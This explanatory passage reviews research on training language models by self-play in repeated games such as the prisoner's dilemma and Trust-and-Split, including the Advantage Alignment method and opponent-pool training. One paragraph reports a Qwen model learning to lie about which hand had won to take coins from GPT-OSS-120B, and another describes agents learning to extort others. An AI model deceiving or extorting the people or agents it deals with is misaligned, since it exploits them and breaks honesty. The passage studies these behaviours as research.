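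Training can remove the initial cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several families of models by self-play in three repeated two-player games. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to a higher payoff for the agent. Every family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, which the prompts didn't name, models whose payoffs started above the mutual-defection payoff gradually fell to it.

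In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. A coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, depending on privately dealt hands of rock, paper or scissors. The agents exchange messages and then each demands a number of coins. If the demands add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to their demands. If the agent who values the coins more always takes them all, each averages 50 per round. After ordinary training, the agents described their hands honestly and then both demanded all ten coins, so each averaged 27.5.

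Demanding all ten coins is the maximin strategy, because it always secures at least five, and so at least 27.5 on average. It is also a punishing strategy, because it holds the other agent to 27.5. Self-play led to the safe solution that an agent would need against an enemy, but this solution gives up almost half the available payoff.

Rewarding both agents for their combined payoff produced almost perfect cooperation, but the resulting agents were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues looked for a method between these extremes and adapted one called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which measures how much better it turned out for the agent than expected. The new method adds

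β × (the other agent's advantage) × (the agent's own recent advantages),

with some discounting. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, training now also reinforces actions that help the other agent. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the other agent. The result resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

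| Trust-and-Split | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Two greedy agents** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Two agents trained on the combined payoff** | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Combined-payoff agent against a greedy agent** | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent against a greedy agent** | 26.2 | 30.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the full method earned 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. The agent also trained against stored earlier versions of itself. In a game about dividing several kinds of items, agents became greedy again without these opponents, but having them didn't prevent greed when β was zero.

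The trained agents also withstood attempts to exploit them. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximize its own payoff against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model learned to claim the coins by misstating which hand had won, and GPT-OSS-120B often conceded. When they repeated this against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner got its highest payoff by cooperating.

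Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still produced greedy agents. The method worked only on Qwen-2.5 models, which are small by current standards, and failed in all three attempts to train an Olmo model with the same settings. It also needs the other agent's rewards during training, so it isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reached cooperation without sharing rewards by changing the training opponents. Their agents were small neural networks that chose each move in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma based on the game's history. Two learners trained only against each other ended in mutual defection. Over ten runs, learners converged to cooperation when they played half their games against another learner and half against random strategies, each defined by five probabilities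 of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round.

Weis and colleagues traced how cooperation emerged in stages. Training against varied opponents taught an agent to work out whom it was facing and adapt within a single game. That made the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent steers it into cooperating on unequal terms. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. When the researchers told the agents which opponent they faced, the agents no longer had to infer it and went back to defecting.

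The mixed pool may suit language models because they already adapt within a conversation, but Weis and colleagues tested it only on small networks in one two-player game. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which self-play on two-player games improved language models' reasoning. In games with several players and hidden teams, however, rewarding models only for winning did not reliably teach them to work out who was on which team.
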